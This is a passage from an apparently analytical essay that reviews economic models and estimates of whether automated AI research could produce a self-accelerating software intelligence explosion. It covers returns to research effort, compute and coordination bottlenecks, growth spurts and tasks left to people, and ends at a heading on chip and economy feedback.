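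The central estimate of β is positive in all five fields, between about 0.5 and 1.3. Software has therefore become harder to improve in percentage terms, as chips and crops have.

The same method reveals little when the historical data are smooth. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues put r at about 0.25, close to the earlier estimate of 0.3, but they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Researcher numbers and productivity had risen together so steadily that 67 years of data provided only about as much information as three independent observations for telling β and λ apart. The amount of Stockfish testing varied more, which gives clearer evidence that testing affected progress (p = 0.004). But developers may have run more tests when new ideas looked promising, which could have biased the estimate in either direction.

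*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that Erdil and Besiroglu also worked on, uses 1.25 as a typical r for software. That is a fair middle value for the table, but r is lower in the one field with detailed data.

### From past software to automated AI research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use these estimates to ask what would happen if AI systems automated all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They conclude that r is probably above 1, so progress would keep accelerating and could produce dramatically better AI within months. They give the computer vision estimate more weight than those for chess and logic solvers because computer vision is closer to modern AI. They also mention a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho worked,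 that suggests r is at least as high for language models.

These estimates need some adjustment before they apply to a closed loop. The figure for computer vision measures how efficiently a system can be trained, whereas the number of artificial researchers depends on how efficiently one can be run. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. They also cite an informal analysis which found that the cost of running a model of fixed ability halved every 3.6 months, though part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for both kinds of efficiency.

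They also count new abilities as software progress. If an improvement raises the useful thinking that AI systems produce by as much as doubling their efficiency would, it counts as one doubling. Most of AI's recent economic value has come from new abilities rather than cheaper versions of old ones, so they believe that estimates based on efficiency alone are too low. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much new abilities add to r.

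On the other hand, researchers may have chosen to study AI because it progressed unusually fast. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which almost half of the algorithm families examined had barely improved on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled their efficiency in under a year on average. If researchers ran out of ways to improve the methods behind today's AI, returns could fall well below past estimates.

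The error range for computer vision alone includes both slowing progress and a mathematical singularity. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. At the bottom of the range, where r is 0.82, each doubling takes 16% longer than the one before. At the central estimate of 1.44, each takes 19% less time, and the equations reach infinity after a little over five months. At the top, where r is 2.42, they reach infinity after three months.

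If r is 0.7 and the first doubling again takes a month, Eth and Davidson calculate that software would improve about 30-fold in the first year and much less in later years. They very roughly compare the first year's gain with the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems, which also includes gains from more and better hardware.

### What growing computing power hides

The number of AI researchers has grown, and so has the computing power they have for testing ideas. If the extra computing power caused some of the progress, research effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and an estimate of r that divides by headcount alone is too high.

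The choice of which research inputs to count can decide whether the estimate of r is clearly above 1 or right next to it. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles and computing power for experiments grows 3.3-fold. If only researchers count, r is the logarithm of 3 divided by the logarithm of 2, or about 1.6. If people account for one third of research effort and computing power for the other two thirds, r falls to about 1.07. All of these assumed values are within or close to the ranges that Cunningham and colleagues collect for leading AI companies.

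Computing power may also have inflated the measured gains in efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the usual source for the speed of these gains. They estimated that language models needed about 22,000 times less computing power in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They replaced the components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more computing power it then needed.

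Most individual improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements made the small model 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. They included the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, which were introduced in 2017 and are the basis of today's language models. Even with generous allowances for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test, such as better training data, the total came to less than 100-fold. The accepted figure is at least 290 times as large.

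Most of the gap closed when they looked at larger models. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power, from about eightfold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to the computing power of 2023, they estimated that switching to an early style of transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. Another 3.7-fold saving came from the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which is to increase model size and training data in equal proportion as computing power grows. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

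When a gain depends on scale, "algorithmic progress" is partly a result of spending more on computers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress yields perhaps a 20-fold gain at small scales, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give from hardware. The measured rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. They consider a series of modern transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, trained with exponentially growing computing power. The efficiency advantage of these models grows by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when compared with ordinary transformers.

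Ho and colleagues left this kind of scale dependence out of their main model because it added little when they fitted it to published results. The experiments are better evidence because they change one thing at a time, while published models differ in many ways at once. But the figure of 352 is extrapolated from tiny models to ones that used far more computing power, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The finding that some gains grow with scale is therefore better supported than the 88% figure.

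If computing power stops growing, some of the measured progress would stop with it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power for training. With T fixed at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A also reaches 100. Capability then stays at 10,000 however good the algorithms become. Artificial researchers could go on making discoveries that nobody had enough computers to use, and capability would take a single step up.

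They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more computers every year and so had little reason to look for anything else. Researchers with a fixed amount of computing power might look for algorithms that use it better, as university laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell from the past record how many such algorithms exist.

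### The threshold of 15% per index point

All the estimates so far concern a future in which AI systems do the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. For this they rewrite their condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product:

r × (capability gained from efficiency) × (research effort gained from capability) > 1

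If AI did all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubled the number of artificial researchers, the last two factors would multiply to 1 and the condition would again be r > 1.

They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Doubling the computing power used for training raises the score by about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a factor of 6.5 in the formula, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. The condition becomes

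1 × 6.5 × (research effort gained per point) > 1

so each point on the index has to add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. The choice of scale makes no difference. If the index had twice as many points, capability would rise by twice as many and each would add half as much.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are successive models from the AI company Anthropic. If switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive, the feedback loop would be strong enough.

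No one has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then about 0.6, and r would have to be at least about 1.7 for the product to reach 1. On this estimate, outside inputs such as people and computing power still drive most AI progress.

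### How easily the verdict changes

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The table applies the same formula to the range of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, with research inputs still tripling every year. They give only the threshold for threefold efficiency growth. The others come from changing the efficiency growth rate alone.

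| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small scale | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training, all scales | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | Whole development process | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | Whole development process | 2.1 | 7% |

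At tenfold growth, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. This reverses the conclusion, even though AI's usefulness to researchers is unchanged. The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 analysis by Ho that covers more of the development process than initial training, so the figure can't simply be dismissed as an outlier.

But the reversal holds only if the fourfold productivity gain is also right, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. Even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% per point, which is below the lowest threshold in the table. People are also only one of the inputs to research. If they make up a third of the inputs and everything else stays the same, making them four times as productive raises total research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

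Faster growth in research inputs would also raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave out this growth because they don't know how much of research spending goes to running these systems. If it were a tenth, and this input grew 100-fold over a year, the threshold would be nearly 10%, just above the estimated gain, even with tenfold growth in algorithmic efficiency.

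They suggest another way to estimate the missing factor. Each point on the index is equivalent to having about 15% to 30% more computing power for running AI. For a point to add 15% to total research effort, the input it improves would have to make up between half and all of research spending. Computing power for artificial researchers probably makes up much less than that today.

The formula estimates r by simple division, which gave a value almost three times too high for Stockfish. It also treats better algorithms and more computing power as interchangeable, which Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to doubt. If algorithmic gains were worth only half as much on fixed hardware, the factor of 6.5 would fall to 3.25 and the threshold would double. The calculation is very rough, but most of these corrections make self-sustaining acceleration less likely at present, so the original verdict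 of "not yet" seems more likely to be right than its reversal.

### Signs that the feedback is getting stronger

An average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. Early language models did not help AI researchers, so making them slightly better added nothing to research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those would have added about 19%, enough to pass the original threshold.

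They give several other reasons to think that the feedback is strengthening. The amount of code merged per Anthropic engineer each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared AI systems with its researchers at choosing what to do next in a project. Models from 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the use of coding systems also suggests that its researchers find them much more valuable than before.

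Choosing well is more relevant to the loop than writing more code, because extra code may do little to improve the next model. All three figures come from companies describing their own work, and none measures how much faster algorithmic efficiency improved as a result. They are decent evidence that the last factor in the formula is rising, but not that it has reached 15%.

METR's 2026 study of the NanoGPT speed contest tested the contribution of AI agents more directly. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Their 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, an average speedup of about 4% each. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour, so doubling the speed again would cost about $175,000.

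The researchers then gave AI agents the same task and counted the cost of running both the agents and their experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People cost more at the start, but their returns diminished much more slowly. Agents therefore achieve a larger speed-up than people on small budgets, while people achieve a larger one on large budgets. METR calls the level of spending at which the two are equal the "expenditure horizon".

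This is good evidence that running more of the same agents adds little once they have found the easy improvements. That weakens the part of the feedback in which more efficient AI supplies more artificial researchers. It doesn't show what happens when the agents become more capable, since a better model may find improvements that the earlier one missed. The agents' cost curve also comes from a single run on one small model, so progress could stop at a quite different point in other runs or with other models.

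### Two conditions instead of one

Most estimates of r assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

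In this model, people do the tasks that AI can't, and the tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Let α be the share that AI can do and L the number of human researchers. However many artificial researchers there are, total research effort can't exceed

L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited artificial labour raises research effort only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. At nine tenths of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

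Capability alone is not enough for strong feedback. If AI could do every task but supplied only as much labour as the human researchers, total effort would merely double. Further automation would spread the same computing power over more tasks without adding researchers.

Tadepalli assumes that better technology raises efficiency and shrinks the human share of tasks at constant rates. Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises for each 1% improvement in technology, and μ the percentage by which the human share falls. Acceleration sustains itself only if both of these returns are above 1:

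efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

If either of the two returns stays below 1, growth eventually slows, however large the other is. If both are above 1, technology reaches infinity in finite time, even though people keep a shrinking share of the tasks forever. A singularity therefore doesn't require complete automation in this model, provided that AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

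Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks that an AI system completes half of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It has doubled every four to seven months. Combining this with how long research tasks take people gives a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return, which comes from existing studies of algorithmic progress, is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that draw every input at random from its range, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases.

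That 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about efficiency. The estimate of 1.07 has such a wide range that, on its own, it would put the chance of an efficiency return above 1 at a little over half. The efficiency return is the smaller of the two in 80% of the simulations. Among the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, 85% accelerate indefinitely, while none do among the fifth with the slowest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

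Tadepalli's result is consistent with the finding that feedback is too weak today. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI adds to research now, while Tadepalli asks where the feedback loop leads if AI keeps taking over tasks at its recent pace. Tadepalli's efficiency return is close to Cunningham and colleagues' r of 1, but this isn't independent confirmation, because both calculations draw on the same studies of algorithmic efficiency.

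The estimate of 3.45 for capability is speculative. METR measures its horizon on software and research tasks with known human completion times, but real research includes much that is harder to define and check. Tadepalli also has to assume a particular mathematical form for how common very long tasks are. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it shows only whether artificial researchers could replace human thinking quickly enough. Even if both returns are above 1, a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration.

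## Research bottlenecks that turn an explosion into a single step

Artificial researchers need computing power both to think and to test their ideas. Better software lets the same hardware run far more researchers, but it may not let it run many more useful experiments. If extra thinking can't make up for the lack of experiments, progress will accelerate at first and then slow down, however many researchers the hardware can run.

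### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how well one input can replace another. For AI research it is

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is the computing power for experiments, L is the labour of human and artificial researchers, and Y is the speed of software progress they produce together at a given level of technology. The weight a sets how much experiments matter relative to labour, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0, each doubling of labour speeds up progress by the same percentage. If ρ is negative, each doubling speeds it up by a smaller percentage than the one before, and progress has a maximum speed while K stays fixed. Economists also use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 when ρ is negative.

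In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson works through the case of ρ = −0.2 with equal weights. With K set at 1, the formula becomes

Y = (0.5 + 0.5·L^(−0.2))^(−5)

As L grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero, which leaves 0.5^(−5), or 32. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The table gives the speed of progress for several values of ρ, with equal weights and the same computing power throughout.

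| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The first tenfold rise in labour has a similar effect at every ρ from 0 to −0.4, so an early acceleration is weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

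Once research can't go any faster, its rising difficulty slows technology's growth. Suppose λ = 1, β = 0.3, and the number of artificial researchers doubles whenever software becomes twice as efficient. The loop then starts out equally strong at ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0, technology's growth rate rises as A^0.2 and the loop reaches a singularity. At ρ = −0.2, the growth rate peaks at only 1.5 times its starting value, when software has improved about 69-fold. It falls back to its starting value after an 8,000-fold improvement, and to 37% of that value after a millionfold one.

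### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They first worked out what a singularity would require once AI can fully replace human researchers and hardware stays fixed. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight has to exceed 1, so with equal weights r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative. A fixed group of people could then reach a singularity without help from AI, which they find fairly implausible.

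Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies respond to prices. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. If companies then more than double their computing power per employee, σ is above 1, and if they less than double it, σ is below 1. The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Their main estimates use only 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

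The baseline version measures raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, artificial researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computers. The other version measures how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grew.

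The two answers differ because the price of computing fell while the largest models grew. Raw computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spent a larger share of their budgets on experiments even as these became more expensive, that suggests they couldn't easily use labour instead.

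Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right. The baseline has better data, but adding the size of the largest models to the calculation changes σ enormously, which shouldn't happen if the baseline is correct. The other version depends on a very rough assumption. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. They also had to guess many wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and their staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees.

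The baseline result also depends on which years are included and how computing prices are calculated. With only data from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. With computing prices calculated differently, it is 0.89, which with equal weights would limit any speed-up in progress to roughly 300-fold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still called these findings inconclusive a year later. That seems right, and σ, the most important number in the argument about computing power, remains essentially unmeasured.

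### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

There are no good estimates of ρ for AI research, so sceptics have used estimates from the rest of the economy. According to Davidson, these range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between twofold and 100-fold. A study of US manufacturing, for example, implies a ρ of about −0.4 and a cap of about sixfold.

Davidson replies that the formula may not hold so far outside past experience. Economists typically estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. Over a small range, the curves for different values of ρ nearly coincide. If labour doubles from an equal balance, progress speeds up by 41% at ρ = 0, 40% at ρ = −0.2 and 33% at ρ = −1. Even with good data on such a doubling, economists could hardly distinguish a ceiling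 of 32 (ρ = −0.2) from no ceiling (ρ = 0). Davidson is right about this, but his argument only removes the evidence for a low ceiling, without showing that the ceiling is high.

Davidson gives other reasons to expect a higher ceiling in AI research than in a factory. The economic estimates are about adding workers, while AI systems would also become smarter and think faster. In a small survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. The median answer was six times. Very capable researchers could also learn more from each experiment, stop failing ones early and rely more on small tests. He therefore considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible.

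He also argues that the scarce input is the number of experiments rather than computing power. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic might answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and better algorithms don't make those more numerous. Davidson replies that if those experiments were essential, progress should then have slowed over the past decade, because the world could run fewer and fewer of them as the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips.

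This argument is strong against a σ near zero but weaker against a moderate bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic gains grow with scale, so researchers may have kept up the pace partly because their models kept getting larger.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, bottlenecks would have little effect early in an explosion but could stop it after several orders of magnitude of growth. He gives a 10–40% chance that algorithms alone could multiply effective training computing power (the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) by at least 100,000 in less than a year. Even an increase that large could end at a ceiling, which would make it an enormous single step.

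### How many researchers can usefully work at once

A large research workforce can also be hard to use for reasons that more computers wouldn't solve. Two teams that write the same paper produce only one useful paper, whereas adding an identical factory doubles the output of goods. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the usual growth models understate this problem. They account for duplicated work by raising the number of researchers to the power λ, but at any positive λ, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. At λ = 0.5, for example, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast.

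Trammell considers how a robot factory could produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, might let them do more of this work in parallel, but someone has to develop those tools first.

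AI research has two limits of this kind. First, training runs and experiments contain long chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra chips can run more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or other technical advances can shorten each one. Second, researchers can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because there are too many. A model with 10 trillion adjustable numbers would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each number could take only two values. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts the limit from sequential steps, known in computing as Amdahl's law, with Gustafson's law, which says that people can use extra processors to tackle larger problems instead of finishing the same problem sooner. A huge artificial workforce could similarly explore many more directions, even if it had to wait just as long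 for each result.

The other limit is coordination. Researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Under Brooks's law, communication in a team grows with the square of its size. A million researchers form about 500 billion pairs, so most pairs can't exchange results directly.

Trammell therefore proposes that effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current "parallelization technology" can use. This technology includes simulators, methods of dividing up work, and software such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. Whether an explosion occurs then also depends on how quickly this technology improves.

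To illustrate his three cases with numbers, let λ and β both be 1, so that effective effort must grow as fast as technology A to keep A's growth rate steady. Suppose that AI makes the available effort grow in proportion to A^1.25, and that technology initially grows at 100% a year, with parallelisation already at its limit.

- If the usable amount of effort grows at least as fast as the available amount, the standard result holds. The growth rate rises as A^0.25, and technology reaches a singularity after four years.
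- If the usable amount grows more slowly than the available amount but faster than technology, say as A^1.1, there is still an explosion. The growth rate rises as A^0.1, and the singularity comes after ten years.
- If the usable amount grows only in proportion to A, the growth rate stays at 100% a year, however many researchers are available.

In the last case, growth can become faster without accelerating forever. Artificial researchers can start with the same knowledge and share code and results instantly, so replacing people with them could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. If the jump made ten times as much effort usable, growth would become ten times as fast and stay at that rate. If usable effort grew more slowly than A, even this faster growth would fade.

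Trammell still expects that automating research will most probably produce an explosion. He thinks people have historically improved their methods of working in parallel quickly enough that having too few researchers usually held progress back more. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, since each system can become more intelligent and better at judging which ideas to pursue. Artificial researchers presumably wouldn't leave to found competing companies. Copies of today's models share the same biases, and Trammell suspects a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. But developers could eventually make artificial researchers more varied in their thinking than a human team.

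These are reasonable grounds for optimism about parallel work, but the historical argument is weak. Human research workforces grew by a few per cent a year, which gave people decades to develop laboratories, journals and management methods. An artificial workforce could grow a thousandfold much faster. Trammell himself says that researchers have barely studied how quickly parallelisation can improve.

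He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and measure how much larger the groups can get before this happens. The fixed time and common starting point help separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem. METR's NanoGPT study didn't separate the two, because it measured how progress changed as spending rose, and agents that spend more also face harder remaining problems.

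### Why progress can surge and stop

AI may also be much better at improving some parts of its own software than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", and illustrate them with two processes that are both necessary for building a model. The total cost in computing power is the sum of the two costs, so overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose AI can improve only A₂.

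For example, the first process might use 10 units of computing power and the second 90. The table shows how overall efficiency changes as AI improves the second process. In the last column, research effort is proportional to overall efficiency, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Improvement in A₂ | Total cost | Overall efficiency, relative to the start | Growth rate of overall efficiency, relative to the start |
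|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2-fold | 55 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 6-fold | 25 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 10-fold | 19 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 100-fold | 10.9 | 9.2 | 0.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 10.1 | 9.9 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Growth almost doubles and then collapses, although AI never gets worse at improving A₂. At the start, a 1% gain in A₂ raises overall efficiency by 0.9%. After A₂ has improved a hundredfold, another 1% gain raises overall efficiency by only 0.08%, because the process that AI can't improve now uses almost all of the resources. The surge makes the software ten times as efficient, a single step of just over three doublings. After that, progress depends on how quickly people can improve A₁ without AI's help.

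A spurt can also end because a process approaches its own limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of what the chip can do, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Other kinds of algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

For the same reason, a single measurement of the feedback can't show how long acceleration will last. Even if a new model raised research effort by more than the threshold of about 15% per index point, the feedback could fall below it again once AI had made the easiest improvements.

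### Tasks that AI can't do

A spurt ends because AI leaves part of the software unchanged, and leaving part of the research process to people has a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. Three things determine how much AI speeds up the laboratory's research: the share of tasks that machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. The parameter θ (theta) measures the last of these and works like ρ in the formula for labour and computing power.

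Jones mostly uses θ = −1 and assumes that machines currently account for a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, research would become only 2.25 times as fast. If AI improved only half of that machine work, because the rest involves things like telescopes and laboratory equipment, the limit would be 1.44. Taking over more human tasks makes a far bigger difference. If people keep a fraction h of the tasks they do now, and machines are infinitely good at all the others, the maximum speed-up is

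(2h/3)^(−2)

This gives a ceiling of fourfold if AI takes over 25% of human tasks, ninefold at 50%, 225-fold at 90% and 22,500-fold at 99%. The ceiling disappears only if AI takes over all of them.

Automating many tasks doesn't achieve much either unless machines are very good at them. If machines go from doing half of all tasks to doing all of them, with the same average advantage over people as before, research again becomes only 2.25 times as fast. Tadepalli's separate conditions for capability and efficiency follow a similar logic. Jones also expects percentage growth to rise more at first than in the long run, as it would after any sudden increase in research effort.

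He cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found a negative θ in every field, with a typical value of about −1. He also notes that his computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast, evidently because other tasks still limit it.

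The example is convincing evidence that bottlenecks exist, but it doesn't establish θ = −1 for AI research. Ahmadpoor and Jones compared teams of different people, and such teams vary far less than a human and a superintelligence would. Applying the formula to superintelligence therefore extrapolates as far beyond the data as the formula Davidson criticises. Jones expects large differences between fields. A superintelligence could multiply progress enormously where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design, but slow experiments would remain a bottleneck in drug development or particle physics. AI research falls in between, because it consists mostly of thinking and programming but also needs large computing experiments.

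Some research tasks still left to people require judgement. R&D World, a trade publication, describes a test in which AI agents read the literature, set up their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results without human help. The agents had trouble deciding which hypothesis was worth a week of computing time, recognising when an approach had failed, and telling whether the finished work was good enough to publish. If people have to make these decisions for every project, faster experiments will mostly increase the number of projects waiting for a decision.

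### How to tell a passing bottleneck from a lasting one

A bottleneck is temporary if progress in AI relieves it quickly enough. Training data may be an example. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of high-quality data as a possible constraint, but they also cite an argument by Anson Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data. If so, AI progress would itself ease the data shortage.

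Whether the tasks left to people stop the acceleration depends on how fast AI takes them over. In Jones's formula, halving the share left to people quadruples the maximum speed of research. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, problems become four times as hard each time technology improves about 5.7-fold. If AI halves the human share more than once per 5.7-fold improvement, the maximum speed rises faster than the difficulty and never stops the acceleration, even though people always keep some tasks. If AI halves it less often, the maximum eventually slows growth. A list of the tasks that AI can't do today is therefore little help in predicting whether growth will slow, unless we also know how quickly the list is shrinking.

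Tadepalli counts acceleration as self-sustaining only if the growth rate keeps rising however far technology advances, so a temporary surge does not count. In the long run, doubling all the research ever done would raise the growth rate by only 5% at his central estimate of 1.07 for the weaker of the two returns. At a return of 0.8, the same doubling would lower it by 13%. A few years of ordinary data would not be enough to distinguish these cases reliably.

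Experiments could provide more evidence, particularly about computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Using AI labour instead of human labour could make these experiments cheaper. Companies could also ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still.

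Such tests need to go well beyond the present balance between labour and computers, where the different values of ρ give nearly the same answer. After labour has grown a thousandfold on fixed hardware, the next doubling of labour speeds up progress by 41% at ρ = 0, but by only 14% at ρ = −0.2 and 0.05% at ρ = −1. A company that can run very large numbers of AI agents could test this by holding experimental computing power fixed and adding agents. To allow for Trammell's limit, it would need to repeat the test with better coordination tools. If better tools made the extra agents useful again, computing power was not what had held them back.

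To track growth spurts, Cunningham and colleagues recommend recording which kinds of algorithm AI improves most. They expect larger gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, than in designing new model architectures, where checking takes many. If the gains stayed in the easily checked algorithms while most of the remaining cost shifted to architecture design, progress would soon stall. If AI began improving architectures too, another spurt could start before the first had faded.

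## Feedback through chips, capital and the whole economy

If AI improves only its own software, the supply of computers may eventually limit its progress. But AI could also help design better chips, run the factories that make them, and raise the income that pays for both. This would give AI research more computing power, so the combined feedback might still lead to a singularity even if feedback through software alone is too weak.

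### How weak loops add up

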